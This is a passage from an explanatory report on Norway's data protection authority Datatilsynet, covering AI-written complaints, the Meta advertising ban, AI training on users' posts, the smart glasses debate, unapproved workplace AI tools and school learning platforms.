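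Datatilsynet has mostly found that AI makes complaints less clear, even though language models write fluently and know something about the law. The complaints typically cite a wide range of legal provisions and demands, some irrelevant and some nonexistent, and the case officer has to check them all. They also describe events in such general terms that it is hard to find out what happened, which use of data the person objects to, and whether they have contacted the organisation in question. A short message in the person's own words might well have answered these questions.

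Coll wrote in her foreword that AI increased the volume of complaints and often made the texts more complex. She quoted a colleague who said of the work, "It doesn't feel like helping a human being, but helping a machine."

AI does not account for the whole increase. Datatilsynet had introduced a digital complaint form on its website, which may have made people more willing to complain. But complaints to the Swedish and Danish authorities have also grown strongly, which a Norwegian form cannot explain. Datatilsynet assumes that language models and AI-based search have made it easier to discover the right to complain and to write a complaint.

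Individuals sent an average of 75 complaints a month in 2024 and 154 in 2025, an increase of 79. AI-written complaints rose by 50 from one May to the next. If May was a typical month, that rise is roughly equal to well over half of the overall increase. AI probably caused less of the increase than that, since some of these people would have complained anyway. Some of the others may have had good reasons to complain but lacked the confidence to write to a public authority without help, so the growth may not be purely a nuisance.

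The authority has responded mostly with administrative changes. It sorts complaints by how much attention they need, uses templates and standard texts, and has put more law students on casework alongside its lawyers. It has also considered giving lower priority to certain types of complaint. Coll wrote that the authority was offering guidance to the public and using AI and other tools in its own operations. It had also looked at tools that could help with casework. She wanted this use of AI to be responsible and ethical, with measurable gains such as time freed for other tasks.

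AI could plausibly help case officers sort long complaints or pick out the facts in them. It cannot supply facts the complainant left out, so someone would still have to ask for them. Changes to the complaint form might help more, such as required fields for what happened and when the complainant contacted the organisation.

Datatilsynet warned of a considerable risk that complaints will tie up all its legal and technical staff if the trend continues. It has told the ministry and the Privacy Appeals Board that being obliged to handle minor complaints is a problem.

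## Cases and public statements on AI products, 2023 to 2026

Both large and small cases can take up a lot of staff time at Datatilsynet. The authority logged 1,708 hours on its action against Meta from mid-July to the end of 2023, about a year's work for one person. The actual total was higher, because the authority only began recording hours in July.

### The ban on Meta's behavioural advertising

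The case concerned behavioural advertising, in which Meta tracks what Facebook and Instagram users do and chooses ads for them accordingly. It did not concern chatbots or language models, but it tested how far Norway can go against a technology company supervised by a regulator in Ireland.

Under the GDPR, Meta needed a legal basis for this use of data. It first relied on Article 6(1)(b), which lets a company use the data it needs to fulfil a contract with the user. The Irish authority was inclined to accept this, according to Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2023*, but Datatilsynet and other authorities formally objected, and the EDPB found the practice unlawful. Meta had until April 2023 to comply. It then switched to Article 6(1)(f), legitimate interest, arguing that its interests outweighed those of its users.

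Datatilsynet disagreed and asked the Irish authority to step in. That summer the EU Court of Justice ruled in the Bundeskartellamt case that Meta could not base its behavioural advertising on legitimate interest. The Irish authority provisionally concluded that Meta was probably breaking the law but did not plan corrective measures.

In urgent cases, the GDPR lets a national authority act for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. Datatilsynet used this exception in July 2023 to ban the practice in Norway. In August, when it became clear that Meta would not comply, Datatilsynet added a coercive fine of 1 million kroner a day. Meta asked Oslo District Court to suspend the decisions, but the court refused on 6 September.

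Datatilsynet then asked the EDPB to make the ban permanent and extend it to the whole EEA. In October the EDPB agreed and instructed the Irish authority to impose the ban, which it did. No such request had succeeded before. Meta dropped a lawsuit against Datatilsynet and took the dispute to the EU court and the Irish courts instead. In November Meta paid 82.98 million kroner under protest, 86 per cent of the fines Datatilsynet imposed that year.

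Norway alone could stop Meta only within its borders and for three months. A lasting ban required the EDPB and the Irish authority, which was the lead authority. The Irish authority did not intend to act at the time, but Norway's temporary ban brought the matter before the EDPB. Datatilsynet thought the outcome might have changed the balance of power between Europe's data protection authorities. Coll wrote that it takes courage to stand up to giants, and called the case an important victory for privacy in Norway and Europe.

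The ban covered only advertising based on contract or legitimate interest, so Meta continued the practice on the basis of users' consent. Datatilsynet strongly doubted that this consent was valid and planned to pursue the matter in 2024. The following year, in its response to a bill on the EU's Digital Services Act, it argued that the government should look into a general ban on behavioural advertising. The bill included a ban on such advertising to children, but Datatilsynet pointed out that it is hard to know who is a child online.

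### AI training on users' posts

Social media companies, including Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn, began training generative AI on their users' content in earnest in 2025, and many people contacted Datatilsynet about it. Coll wrote in her foreword that concern about privacy at the large international technology companies had grown, especially over the training of AI models.

As in the advertising case, the Irish authority leads because of where the companies are based. It investigates and circulates a draft decision, and the other authorities concerned can object. Datatilsynet is usually one of those other authorities. In 2025 it was a concerned authority in 381 new cross-border cases and the lead in only 50.

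Datatilsynet sent the platforms comments on AI training through the Irish authority and followed up the issue in the EDPB. Commenting is a much weaker tool than the 2023 ban. The urgent procedure still existed, but in 2023 Datatilsynet had been able to cite a new EU judgment on the practice it wanted to stop.

Datatilsynet wrote detailed guidance for users on what the training involves and how to opt out, which it could do quickly without Ireland. However, opting out only helps people who hear about it in time, and it does less for those who appear in other people's photos and posts.

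### The smart glasses debate

Coll has taken her clearest personal position on smart glasses, which look like ordinary eyewear but contain a camera, a microphone and often an AI assistant. Norwegian opticians were selling Meta's glasses by summer 2026, and the AI researcher Inga Strümke saw them there as part of an eyewear subscription. Strümke (2026) argued in *Seriously, what's wrong with us?* that consumer power is not enough when the glasses can film and identify people without their knowledge.

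The Socialist Left Party (SV) wanted to ban glasses that can film people unnoticed. Karianne Tung, then minister of digitalisation, refused. She thought Norwegian law already protected people well against illegal surveillance (Trong-Johansen, 2026, *Vil ikke forby overvåkningsbriller*). She said a ban would not happen "on my watch" (quoted in Nygård-Hansen, 2026, *Karianne Tung har snudd, men Meta har tiden på sin side*).

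Datatilsynet published guidance on smart glasses that summer, around the time the French authority took up the subject, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. On 9 July, Mehammer (2026) reported in *Datatilsynet gir råd* that Datatilsynet was giving advice and that Meta was tightening privacy. Meta's changes did not satisfy Coll.

Later in July, Coll told the legal magazine Juristen that Norway needed at least a debate and a good, quick inquiry. Until then, "one could have considered" halting sales, if there was legal authority to do so. She agreed that current rules apply but found it "a bit passive and reactive" to say so, and said society can also ban things when the rules prove insufficient. She objected that sales had started before the rules on uses such as facial recognition were in place. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Datatilsynet* summarized the interview under the headline claim that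 Stortinget should stop the sales, which is stronger than what Coll said.

Coll's reservation about legal authority is important because Norway might not be able to ban smart glasses. Under the EEA agreement, a country generally can't block goods lawfully on sale elsewhere in the area unless it has a good reason and goes no further than necessary. Datatilsynet had not examined whether these rules would allow a ban. Protecting privacy is a serious reason, but Norway would probably find it easier to defend a ban on one function, such as facial recognition, than a ban on the whole product.

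Tung argued on 11 August in Digi.no's *Vi skal regulere teknologien* (2026) that the rules on personal data, copyright and crime apply whether someone films with a phone, a pen or a pair of glasses. She wrote that a legislator who writes new rules for each product will always be regulating yesterday's technology. The glasses can also help people with impaired sight by describing the surroundings and reading text aloud. Tung preferred to regulate harmful use and make demands of the companies, and said that schools and other institutions could set their own rules. But she thought the glasses should not have facial recognition.

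Coll replied the next day that the current laws were written with other challenges in mind and that smart glasses needed specific regulation on top of the European rules on privacy and AI. This contradicted a recent opinion piece by three ministers, according to MLex's *Smart glasses need specific regulation, Norwegian privacy regulator says* (2026). Coll also said the companies behind the glasses collected too much personal data, which made it unrealistic to expect the authorities to crack down on misuse.

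The limits of the GDPR give Coll's argument a good deal of support. The regulation does not cover what people do for purely personal purposes, so Datatilsynet can seldom act against a private person who films strangers for their own use. It does cover Meta's use of the recordings, but the Irish authority leads on that. The penal code may apply to secret filming, but as Nygård-Hansen objected, that is little help to people who never discover they were filmed. Tung was right that existing law applies to the glasses, but that does not show that anyone can enforce it.

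On 25 August, Tung changed her position and called for stricter rules for smart glasses and similar devices. She also mentioned a possible ban on recognising other people's faces in public, according to Euronews' *Norway moves to tighten rules on use of smart glasses* (2026). She announced an expert group and encouraged employers to consider their own guidelines, in Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tung vil ha strengere regulering av smartbriller* (2026). Datatilsynet had called for a national ban on remote biometric identification the year before, according to Biometric Update's *Norway's data privacy watchdog seeks ban on remote biometric identification*. Coll was one of several critics that summer, so it is hard to say how much she contributed to Tung's change of position.

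The Consumer Council welcomed the announcement but urged opticians to stop selling the glasses until it was clear whether they were legal. SV's Kirsti Bergstø called the announcement too weak because it did not deal with hidden recording. She wanted the government to consider banning the glasses themselves, with solutions for people who need them as an aid, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil ha strengere regulering av smartbriller*. Nygård-Hansen thought Tung had made a real change but chosen the slowest route. The experts must first give advice, and the ministry must then study it and consult on any proposals, while the glasses will keep spreading.

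The expert group partly meets Coll's request for a quick inquiry, but sales continued. In October the EU's central data protection body also said that AI glasses must give a clear warning before they film, according to Digi.no's *Smartbriller bør gjøre opptaket åpenbart* (2026). A warning would make secret filming harder, but it would not give passers-by a way to refuse.

### Unapproved AI tools at work

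Datatilsynet has more power over employers than over private individuals, and it often learns about employers' use of AI from breach notifications. In 2025 these notifications mainly concerned a lack of control over both approved and unapproved tools. In many cases employees had used an unapproved tool to record and transcribe online meetings without the other participants' consent.

The authority estimated that it received 30 to 40 notifications about uncontrolled AI use between summer 2025 and summer 2026, according to *Advarer om ukontrollert KI-bruk i kommunene* (Rognsvåg, 2026), an article on the developer news site kode24. Many came from municipalities. The article describes the notifications as cases about AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own, but several of its examples are simpler tools that transcribe or summarise.

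The AI tool Read AI joins a meeting as if it were a participant. It tracks who says what, how much each person talks and their tone of voice, then e-mails everyone a recording and a transcript. People who click through become users themselves and bring the tool into their later Teams meetings. Sara Rossebø, an adviser at Datatilsynet, compared this spread to a virus. At the University of Oslo, a seemingly minor breach involving 59 Read AI users led to the discovery that about 17,000 employees and students had been able to give unapproved suppliers access.

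The other main problem is AI built into web browsers. Employees assume they can use the free version of Copilot because it is already there, but it can read and summarise documents open in a case or archive system. The employer may strictly control who can open a file but have no control over what the browser does with the text. Eirik Gulbrandsen, Rossebø's colleague, said that a browser extension can in principle read everything on the page, store it and share it with third parties.

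Datatilsynet advises employers to block unapproved apps centrally, let only the host admit participants to a meeting, and check what each software update adds. It also advises them to train their staff and write internal guidelines.

Thirty to forty notifications is only about 1 per cent of the roughly 3,000 that Datatilsynet receives a year. The true number of incidents is probably much higher, because organisations can only report what they have discovered. Gulbrandsen said the basic problem was that organisations don't know how their staff use AI. The cases are also hard to count in the statistics, because AI has no category of its own and Datatilsynet files them under access control, system errors or "other".

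### Digital learning tools in 50 municipalities

Datatilsynet found a similar lack of control in schools. In spring 2025 it wrote to 50 municipalities about the digital learning platforms used in primary and lower secondary schools. It then visited a few of the municipalities, meeting the municipal leadership and a school. Headteachers or individual teachers often chose the tools without a proper assessment by the municipality. Coll called the findings "alarming" and wrote that schools were using hundreds of tools that nobody had assessed well enough.

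The inspection covered digital tools in general, but it matters for AI, which is now entering schools. A municipality that doesn't know which tools its teachers use can't know which of those tools contain AI or what happens to the pupils' data. Pupils seldom have a choice about using these tools. Datatilsynet also noted that large suppliers such as Google, Apple and Microsoft influence how schools handle personal data.

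Datatilsynet used the inspection mainly to give guidance. It made recommendations to the municipalities and called for a national support service, so that each municipality would not have to assess the same products alone. Two state bodies, Sikt and the Directorate for Education and Training, began setting one up that autumn. Datatilsynet also found that schools assess free services less thoroughly than paid ones, so it went on to examine free apps and websites that pupils use.

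### Privacy, trust and innovation

Coll has made her general argument about AI mainly in her forewords to the authority's annual reports. In the foreword she signed in March 2024, she wrote that AI had come into general use in 2023. She argued that AI systems need data, much of it personal, and that people must be able to trust the systems and the organisations behind them. That trust depends on using personal data lawfully and ethically, so she described the GDPR as "a framework for trust in the digital Norway". She accepted that following the rules would not always give quick solutions, but argued that a robust society and democracy need privacy in the long run.

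In March 2026 Coll argued that privacy is part of the foundation for making use of AI. People must trust digital services before they will use them, she said, and Norway's digital transition depends on people using them. She added that the geopolitical situation made it necessary to think about innovation and security at the same time.

This argument is useful to a regulator whose government wants the whole public sector to use AI by 2030, because it presents privacy as a help towards that goal. It is plausible for services such as a health app, which people can refuse to use or give false information to. But neither foreword offers evidence that stronger privacy leads to more innovation, and people often use services they don't trust. Tung described trust in Meta as worn thin, yet Facebook and Instagram remain popular in Norway.

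In both forewords, Coll discusses AI in terms of personal data and trust, which is natural for the head of a data protection authority, so they are weak evidence of her views on the wider dangers of advanced AI. She comes closest to that subject in the 2024 foreword, where she compares AI to a revolution, with rapid and dramatic changes whose consequences are hard to see while they are happening.

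Some organisations that deal with Datatilsynet told DFØ, in its evaluation, that they find the authority too cautious about what the law allows. Coll had already asked for such views in 2023, when the authority invited more than 160 companies and public bodies to say how it could be more useful to them. The project was called Kvist ("branch"), after the idea of moving from the safe trunk out onto the "operational branch". Datatilsynet included several of the suggestions it received in its plan for 2024. Since then, its main message on data sharing has been that sharing is important for solving problems in society but must stay within responsible limits, and that people must understand what is shared and why.
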